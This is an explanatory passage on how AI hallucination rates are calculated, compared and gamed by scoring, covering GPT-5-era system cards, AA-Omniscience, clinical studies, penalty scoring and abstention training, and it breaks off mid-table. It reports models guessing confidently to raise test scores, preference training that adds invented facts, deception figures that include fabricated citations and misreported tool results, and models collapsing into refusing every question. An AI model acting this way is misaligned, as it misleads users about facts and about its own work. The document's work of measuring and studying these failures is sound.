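Human labels can also be used to correct a grader's rate, if the company publishes how often the grader missed a case and how often it wrongly flagged one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports both for a grader that looks for cases where a model agrees with a user inappropriately. The grader found all 131 cases that most of the human raters had identified, but also flagged 24 of the other 168 responses, so its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity was 0.86. If it flagged 20% of another model's responses and made mistakes at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%. An agreement rate such as OpenAI's 75% isn't enough for this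 calculation. The company also has to repeat the human check when it changes the grader, its prompt or the type of task.

Raters can save time by focusing on cases where graders disagree. Three leading models in Peng and colleagues' study shared only 16% to 21% of their mistakes on average, so comparing their verdicts would expose many errors. Some of these cases will be hard for people too. Experts who reviewed a grader's verdicts for *LLMpedia* (2026) disagreed with the grader most about refuted claims, often because it was unclear whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. Raters should also check a sample of the agreed verdicts, as in adjudication between people.

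Answers in specialised subjects need expert review even when the model graders seem consistent. The eight models in the medical study put Claude Opus 5 first in 69% of their rankings, but the doctors had not finished their own review. Only the doctors can establish whether the answers the models preferred were good medical advice.

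## Calculating a hallucination rate and reading a published one

After raters or a model grader have labelled the errors, a company has to choose what to divide the number of errors by. Three different figures go by the name "hallucination rate":

- The rate per claim is the share of all checked claims that are false or unsupported.
- The rate per response is the share of responses that contain at least one such claim. Some companies count only responses with a major error.
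- The rate per question not answered correctly comes from tests of short factual questions. It leaves out every question the model got right and gives the share of the rest that the model answered wrongly. The remainder are mostly abstentions, in which the model says it doesn't know.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 show how much these figures can differ. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it responds, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers.

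| What the rate measures | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|
| Claims with an error, ChatGPT prompts | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error, ChatGPT prompts | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all SimpleQA questions | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of SimpleQA questions not answered correctly | 89% |

On SimpleQA, the model answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and left 5% unanswered. The same wrong answers give a hallucination rate of 40% when divided by all the questions, and 89% when divided by the 45% that the model didn't get right. The difference between the results on the ChatGPT prompts and SimpleQA has more to do with the tests, since the model could search the web for the ChatGPT prompts but had to answer SimpleQA from memory.

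### Why GPT-5's claim and response rates were so close

Most responses contain several claims, so the rate per response should be several times the rate per claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* makes this point about a later model. But the two rates for gpt-5-thinking were almost the same. The table gives OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, and for gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, and its predecessor, GPT-4o.

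| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Estimated responses with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The last column assumes independent errors, as in the earlier formula for meeting every constraint in a prompt. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of the average response, which therefore has about 7.5 claims in total, so the share of responses with at least one error is

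$$1 - 0.955^{7.5} \approx 0.29$$

The reported 4.8% is much lower, partly because OpenAI's response rate counts only responses with a major error, while its claim rate also includes minor errors. A slightly wrong date, for example, raises the claim rate but not the response rate.

Clustering also lowers the share of responses that contain a false claim, just as it lowers the share that break a constraint. If a model confuses Nora Tellwright with another chemist, all eight claims in her biography may be false, but only one response contains false claims.

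The published figures give some idea of how much each explanation contributes. The model made about 34 errors per 100 responses. If these were independent, about one in seven would have to be major for 4.8% of responses to contain a major error. If every error were major, all 34 would have to fall in about five responses, which would be almost entirely false. That seems unlikely for a model with web search, so most of the errors were probably minor.

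The choice of rate also affects how much a new model seems to have improved. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 65% fewer errors per claim and 78% fewer responses with a major error. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had 26% fewer errors per claim and 44% fewer responses with a major error. OpenAI published both rates, but a company could publish only the one that shows the larger improvement.

A model's response rate can also fall just because its responses contain fewer claims. GPT-4o's responses averaged about 7.8 claims, and gpt-5-main's averaged about 6.5. If major errors are independent, shortening GPT-4o's responses to 6.5 claims would have reduced its response rate from 20.6% to about 17.5% without making any claim more accurate. A response rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the average number of claims per response.

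Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* again gave error rates for claims and for responses, based on representative ChatGPT prompts. According to the website Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking now had errors in 1.1% of its claims and major errors in 7.3% of its responses. Since August, the share of claims with errors had fallen by three quarters, but the share of responses with major errors had risen by half. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for such comparisons, so the model may have changed. The prompts or the grader may have changed too.

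Aigazine gives a claim rate of 0.8% for the new model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The December test, which measured this model and GPT-5 together, shows that errors fell by about 27%. Comparing the 0.8% with GPT-5's August figure would instead give a fall of 82%.

### Reading AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that uses the rate per question not answered correctly is AA-Omniscience. It asks models to recall facts in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as

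$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Anyone who knows a model's accuracy, *A*, can use this rate to work out how many of all the questions it answered wrongly:

$$\text{wrong share of all questions} = (1 - A) \times H$$

When Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, so it answered 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of all the questions wrongly. Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it got about 39% wrong. The headline "GPT-5 hallucinates 81% of the time" would overstate its share of wrong answers by more than 30 percentage points, even on these difficult questions.

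The test's main score avoids this confusion by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions do not change it. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch, so the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Current models do much better. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it answered 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%, although rounding in the published scores means it could be from 51% to 63%. Its share of wrong answers is about a quarter of GPT-5's, but a hallucination rate of 57% still sounds alarming.

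These results come from version 1.1, released in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original version. Fable 5.2's lead over the 2025 models is therefore, if anything, larger than the figures show. For the same reason, a small drop in a model's score between versions is not evidence that the model got worse.

A model's hallucination rate can rise as the model improves if the rate is calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. A later version correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and does the same on the rest. It now gets 60 right and still gets 30 wrong, but its rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%.

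Models that often abstain when they can't answer correctly have the lowest rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, because the formula multiplies the rate by a number no greater than 1. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model that is unlikely to answer many of the questions correctly. It probably gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but few people would choose it as a source of facts. Readers need the accuracy as well as the hallucination rate to tell a model that answers many questions correctly from one that rarely answers.

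Some of the questions are public, so developers could train on them. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that memorising the public questions hasn't distorted the results much.

### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

OpenAI's 2025 tests used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Its more recent ones use prompts that are likely to cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August 2026, describes three sets:

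- conversations from ChatGPT that depend heavily on facts
- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

A model grader with web access looked for errors in the responses. On all three prompt sets, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial prompts, and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the results don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which the models were most likely to hallucinate.

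Testing models on harder prompts produces more errors for the same amount of grading. If a model makes a serious error in only 1% of ordinary responses, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, which is too few to show whether the next version is better. Harder prompts also focus the test on subjects such as medicine, where errors can do the most damage.

A relative reduction doesn't show how common errors are. A 60% reduction could take a rate from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the underlying rates as 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The difference is about one fewer response with an error in every 38.

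OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It measures whether a new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. These results can differ, since a response may correct a flagged date but get a name wrong. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially when it did little reasoning. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. OpenAI again says it expects these error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use.

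A set of flagged conversations has two further drawbacks. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains too few of the plausible mistakes that raters also tend to miss. It may also favour new models. If some of the conversations came from the older model in the comparison, the set includes prompts that model did particularly badly on, but none that were flagged because the new model failed. The new model would then look somewhat better even if the two were equally accurate overall.

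OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card shows why dividing the rate of invented facts on hard prompts by a fixed number could give a misleading estimate of the ordinary rate. The card uses a similar method for bias, dividing scores on deliberately difficult prompts by ten. For deception, which includes inventing facts or citations and misreporting the results of tools, OpenAI took measurements both in ordinary traffic and on prompts like those that had caused deception before.

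| Model | Ordinary traffic | Prompts chosen to be hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 11.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.4 |

GPT-5.2 had a lower deception rate than GPT-5.1 on both sets, so the hard prompts ranked the two models correctly. But its rate was 79% lower in ordinary traffic and only 54% lower on the hard prompts. A reader who applied GPT-5.1's ratio of ordinary-traffic rate to hard-prompt rate to GPT-5.2 would have estimated a rate of 3.5% in ordinary traffic, more than double the real one.

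A published hallucination rate may not be a rate of factual error. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark appears to test for misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying that it can do something it can't.

### What raters can infer from their own tasks

Raters who spend weeks finding false statements may conclude that a chatbot is wrong most of the time. Their tasks can differ from ordinary use in at least three ways.

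Some projects accept only prompts that make a model fail, as AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge did for instruction following. We can reasonably infer that some projects on factual accuracy do the same.

Suppose a rater tries 200 prompts and submits the ten that produced a false claim. The hallucination rate is 100% among the submitted responses but only 5% among all the prompts tried. Even 5% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the rater was looking for weaknesses. A company that also records the other 190 attempts can at least calculate the 5%. If it keeps only the ten failures, it can study what kinds of errors the model makes but not how often it makes them.

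Raters may also see versions of a model that the public never uses. Preference comparisons work best on responses from the model being trained, so the raters who make them are presumably judging unfinished versions, some of which the company will discard. Ordinary users sometimes receive unreleased models too. For example, OpenAI calculated GPT-5.2's deception rate in ordinary traffic from tests in which it gave the model to some users before release.

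Finally, the model may have no access to search. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with browsing on and off because many applications that developers build on its models don't use browsing, although ChatGPT has it on by default. Model graders checked those responses. Human raters may also see responses written without search, since a company that wants to improve a model's recall of facts has an obvious reason to show them some, but this is again an inference.

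A rater can look for clues about the conditions of a task, such as citations in the response or instructions to find the model's weaknesses. But the company knows those conditions and can record them with each task. Without that record, nobody can later separate failures that raters provoked from those ordinary users would have encountered.

### Rates from hospitals and clinics

Field studies avoid some of these problems because they use the prompts and records that people work with every day, but they still need careful reading. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records. The researchers studied 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals.

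The headline figure of about 12% is the share of clinical facts flagged as hallucinations, not the share of summaries containing one. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of those facts, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary. If the errors were independent, more than 99.9% of the summaries would contain at least one.

Physicians checked the detector on only five other summaries, which contained 295 facts, and agreed with it on 96.95%, or all but nine. Assuming the detector was equally accurate on the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were hallucinations it missed. Five summaries are also a small sample, even with 295 facts, because the facts in one summary may be unusually easy or hard to check.

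The rate doesn't measure what the summaries left out. The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, and a summary can omit an important diagnosis without stating anything false. The output was also unstable. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who regenerated a summary could have received different errors.

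*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advises clinicians in African primary care. Human evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, with a plausible range of 2.5% to 4.5%. This rate is per response, so it isn't comparable with the 12% from the hospitals, which is per fact. A tool that got 12% of its facts wrong would have errors in a far higher share of its responses, unless each response contained almost no facts.

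The study counted clinically inaccurate information as hallucination, even if the model hadn't invented anything. In eight cases, the model misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. Without these eight cases, the rate would be 2.9%. In another 14, it misidentified a drug or expanded an abbreviation wrongly, such as reading "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". For 20 of the 50 responses, the evaluators' comments didn't explain the problem well enough for the researchers to classify it, which is a good reason to require raters to justify their judgments clearly.

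Even when raters agree on which outputs are hallucinations, the rate depends on what they are counted against. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions for problems and raised 101 warnings. Reviewers judged 42 of the warnings to be hallucinations, such as drug interactions that the package insert didn't mention. Each was for a different prescription, so the rate was 20% of prescriptions but 42% of warnings. A clinic manager might use the first figure to estimate how many prescriptions would need a second look, while a pharmacist reading the warnings needs the second to know how many of them are likely to be false.

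Counting only severe hallucinations can lower the rate considerably. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in medical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations were significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The rate of significant hallucinations was therefore about 0.65%. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, at 3.45%.

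### A checklist for a published rate

1. Which model did the company test, and when? The name alone may not be enough. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, a July version in its coding product Codex and an August version in ChatGPT.

2. Where did the prompts come from? Only a representative sample of ordinary use can give a rate for ordinary use, and even then the average may not apply to a particular subject. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI also measured five subjects separately, including law, finance and current events. With browsing on, the model's claim rate was below 1% in all of them.

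3. Which tools and settings did the model have? The 30% improvement that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.2 came from a test with search and the maximum amount of reasoning. Someone using a faster setting may see more errors.

4. What is the unit? The rate should specify whether it is a share of claims, sentences, responses or questions, and which of these it leaves out. A rate per response also needs the average number of claims.

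5. Which errors count? OpenAI's response rates for GPT-5 covered only major errors, but those for GPT-5.6 cover any factual error. A newer model could therefore have a higher rate without being less accurate. Readers also need to know what happened to the claims that nobody could verify.

6. How did the test treat abstentions, and could the model abstain at all? OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images and measured how often GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway. It did so 54% of the time when the instructions about the format were lenient, and 89% of the time when they were strict. Some of the strict prompts told it to output only an integer, which left no room to point out that the image was missing.

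7. Who or what did the grading, and how often was the grader wrong? In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of the claims that an automated checker rejected were true hallucinations. Many of the rejected claims had slightly changed a threshold or the group of patients to which a guideline applied, which made them hard to judge.

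## How grading can reward guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this scoring helps explain why hallucination persists. Their 2025 preprint has a better-known title, *Why language models hallucinate*.

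In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it didn't know. The researchers attribute such answers to pretraining, which makes some errors unavoidable in the base model, and to tests that grade answers only as right or wrong, which discourage developers from teaching the model to say when it doesn't know.

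### Errors that come from pretraining

Even from training text that contains no mistakes, a model can learn spelling far more easily than birthdays, because only spelling follows patterns. If the text never gives Nora Tellwright's birthday, a base model will still complete "Nora Tellwright was born on" with a date, because it looks like the start of a sentence that ends in one.

Kalai and colleagues put a number on this by comparing writing with sorting. Take a collection of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this collection if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

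$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The 2 comes from how the collection is built. The model generates a false statement that passes as valid with probability above 1/*E*, but that statement's probability in the collection is only 1/(2*E*), so the model generates it at least twice as often. The model can also give true statements too low a probability. If it is calibrated, the low-probability statements still have the right total probability, and since few of them are true, most of that total goes to false ones. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each person.

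For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remained unseen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

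This result doesn't prove that chatbots have to hallucinate, because it applies to calibrated models and post-training can change a model's calibration. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The result also doesn't explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

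### Why guessing raises a score

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average under right-or-wrong scoring, and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average, however small *p* is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by popular leaderboards in 2025. Nine of them, including IFEval and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader scores responses to real user prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, but a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

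Rewarding guesses can affect how models rank. For example, researchers gave two OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions, first without saying how they would score the answers, and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
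| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores higher. Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions to GPT-5-mini's results, so most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong.

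The last step in the argument is that developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their test scores, so tests that reward guessing eventually produce models that guess. This is plausible but hard to measure from outside the companies. But companies also track error rates themselves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT prompts, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains a lot.

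### Making wrong answers cost points

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, then give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

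| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 30% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average under right-or-wrong scoring. If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before answering, the same guess loses 1.8 points on average when *t* is 0.75. (The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

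The right confidence threshold for answering a question depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the grading rule in the prompt, as some entrance exams do in their instructions, so that a model can guess on one question and abstain on another.

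To test the idea, they took a simple method for reducing hallucination and asked which kind of scoring would give developers a reason to use it. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives results on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The share of wrong answers is calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so it may be off by a percentage point.

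| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. When the prompts stated how answers would be scored, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers changed the method there so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

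Stating the rule helped even without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often without the check, despite being told the penalty. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A penalty can only work as intended if the model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right.

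### The same incentive in human ratings

Kalai and colleagues write about automated tests, but a similar calculation applies to preference comparisons. Suppose a rater compares a confident answer with "I don't know", and picks the answer unless they notice an error in it. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and raters notice a share *s* of errors, the answer wins with probability

$$1 - s(1-p)$$

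With *p* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.6, the answer wins 58% of the time, even though it is probably wrong. If raters notice fewer than half of all errors, a confident answer wins most comparisons even when it has no chance of being right. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score invented answers above honest ones. Confident wording makes this worse because it lowers the share of errors that raters notice.

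Real raters don't follow such a neat rule. Some may prefer an honest abstention to an answer they can't check, and others may rank "I don't know" last because it is unhelpful. Guidelines can set the order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer third, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Raters can apply that order only after checking the answer, and they shouldn't treat completeness as a sign of truth.

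Graders shouldn't automatically prefer abstention either. "I don't know" is a bad response to a user who asks for the capital of Australia, and rewarding it could encourage hedging like InstructGPT's.

### What InstructGPT and FLAME found

Early evidence that preference training can increase hallucination comes from InstructGPT. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), human raters found that the original GPT-3 hallucinated in 41% of responses. Fine-tuning lowered the rate to 8%, but reinforcement learning, the final stage, raised it to 17%.

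The last stage didn't make the model less truthful in every respect. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was slightly more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to confidently state a falsehood.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by training Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, first on 3,200 prompts with human-written responses and then on preference comparisons. They used an automated tool to count the right and wrong facts in the model's biographies of 183 people.

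| Stage | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After fine-tuning on human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |

Each stage made the biographies more informative and less accurate. Fine-tuning added about 6 right facts and 13 wrong ones, and preference training added 3.5 right and 8 wrong. About 30% of the facts added in each stage were right. Like the guess at 30% confidence, these extra facts raise a score that counts only right facts and lower one that subtracts errors. A model grader preferred the final model's responses to the fine-tuned model's in 73% of comparisons on general instructions.

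The comparisons in this experiment came from the model itself, acting as its own reward model, so they don't show what human raters would have chosen. The result also varied with the task. On a set of 241 factual instructions, preference training raised the accuracy score from 38.6 to 41.6.

Lin and colleagues think fine-tuning did damage because it trained the model to state facts it hadn't learned. They tested this on a smaller Llama 2 model, whose biographies scored 55 for accuracy when it wrote them with retrieved documents and 39 when it wrote them without. But after preference training that favored the first set over the second, its score without documents fell to 24. The model apparently learned to include the same kinds of detail without having the documents. A rater who looks up an obscure date for a model response may therefore do harm as well as good, if the model learns to supply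 dates in general rather than that particular date.

To fix this, they trained the model on its own responses for factual prompts and on human responses for all other prompts, and added comparisons based on accuracy. This raised the final biography score from 42.3 to 47.9 without making the model worse at following instructions. For little-known people, the model wrote shorter biographies with fewer errors.

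### Training models to abstain

The older InstructGPT and FLAME results reflect the particular rewards used, not reinforcement learning in general. Later researchers have used reinforcement learning to reduce errors by changing what earns the reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward based on checking responses against retrieved documents. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in one factual test and 28% in another, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The training also penalised changes from the model's original behaviour, so the easiest way to earn more reward was to keep its high-confidence answers and express doubt about the rest.

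*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward reduced Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model then said "I don't know" to 41% of the questions. If it had rarely abstained before, nearly half of those abstentions replaced right answers. The same reward made another small model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model seldom said "I don't know" during training, so the reward had little to reinforce.

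*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can end up abstaining on everything. A common training method samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers scored −1 and two abstentions scored 0. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions. Early in training, groups like this can push the model towards abstaining before it has found the right answers. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing more from that question.

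*TIAR* (2026) addresses this by varying the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question. If *p* is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right, abstaining earns 1 − 2*p*. The model earns 0.5 for abstaining on a question it gets right a quarter of the time, and loses 0.5 for abstaining on one it gets right three quarters of the time.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its theory of such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme. Its preferred fix is similar to an earlier method that rewards correct answers and separately scores how well the model's stated confidence matches its results. This keeps the model answering, but the stated confidence helps only users who take it into account. A model that was always wrong could still be perfectly calibrated if it always reported 0% confidence.

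Changing how answers are scored can lower error rates, at least in small models on short questions. The evidence for commercial chatbots is weaker. Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and scoring but didn't train a model. Newer chatbots also know more than older ones, so a drop in their errors can't be attributed to scoring alone.

### What users lose when a model abstains

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, so a company whose model often says "I don't know" may lose users to one whose model guesses. A penalty for wrong answers makes a developer decide how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one, but it doesn't remove this conflict. In the consistency experiment, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That trade is good for someone checking a medicine but perhaps poor for someone who wants ideas to look up.

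Users rarely say whether they want a guess or an admission of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that prompts without a stated penalty are closer to real use. A model that adjusts well when told that each error loses 3 points may still misjudge the stakes when somebody simply asks about a drug dose. Tests with unstated penalties could measure that judgement, but their writers would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

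Besides answering in full or saying only "I don't know", a model can also ask what the user means, label a guess as a guess, or leave out a detail it doubts. If the Tellwright biography had said that she joined Harrow Dye Works "in the 1940s", the date would have been right, and specific enough for most readers.

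## How search access and retrieval quality change accuracy

Search lets a model look up a date that it would otherwise guess or leave out. Most chatbots can now search the web, and many companies connect a model to their own documents. In both cases, software fetches pages or documents for the model to use in its response, which developers call retrieval. This improves accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the questions. Even with search, a model can still pick a bad page or misreport accurate information.

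### The same models with and without search

Search helps most when a question has one short answer and some web page states it. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 55% right without search, and GPT-4o got 44%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that with web search, gpt-5-thinking can reach 95.1% and a search version of GPT-4o reaches 90%. About 3% of SimpleQA's own reference answers are wrong, so 95% is close to the maximum.

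Search improves accuracy much less when the model already knows the subject. LongFact's topics are well documented, and Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on it can be as low as about 1% without browsing, so search could lower that rate by about one percentage point at most. OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models with browsing on and off on LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed responses about people, places and concepts. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, so its improvement didn't come only from better searching.

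Fan and colleagues designed the HalluHard test to stay difficult even when models can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many concern obscure material. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

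A model grader then checks up to five claims from each response. It searches for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, is described wrongly, or doesn't support the claim. Models rarely cite sources for code, so the grader checks programming responses for invented packages, functions and installation commands. A response fails if it contains any of these.

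The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways. Both models are about a year old.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
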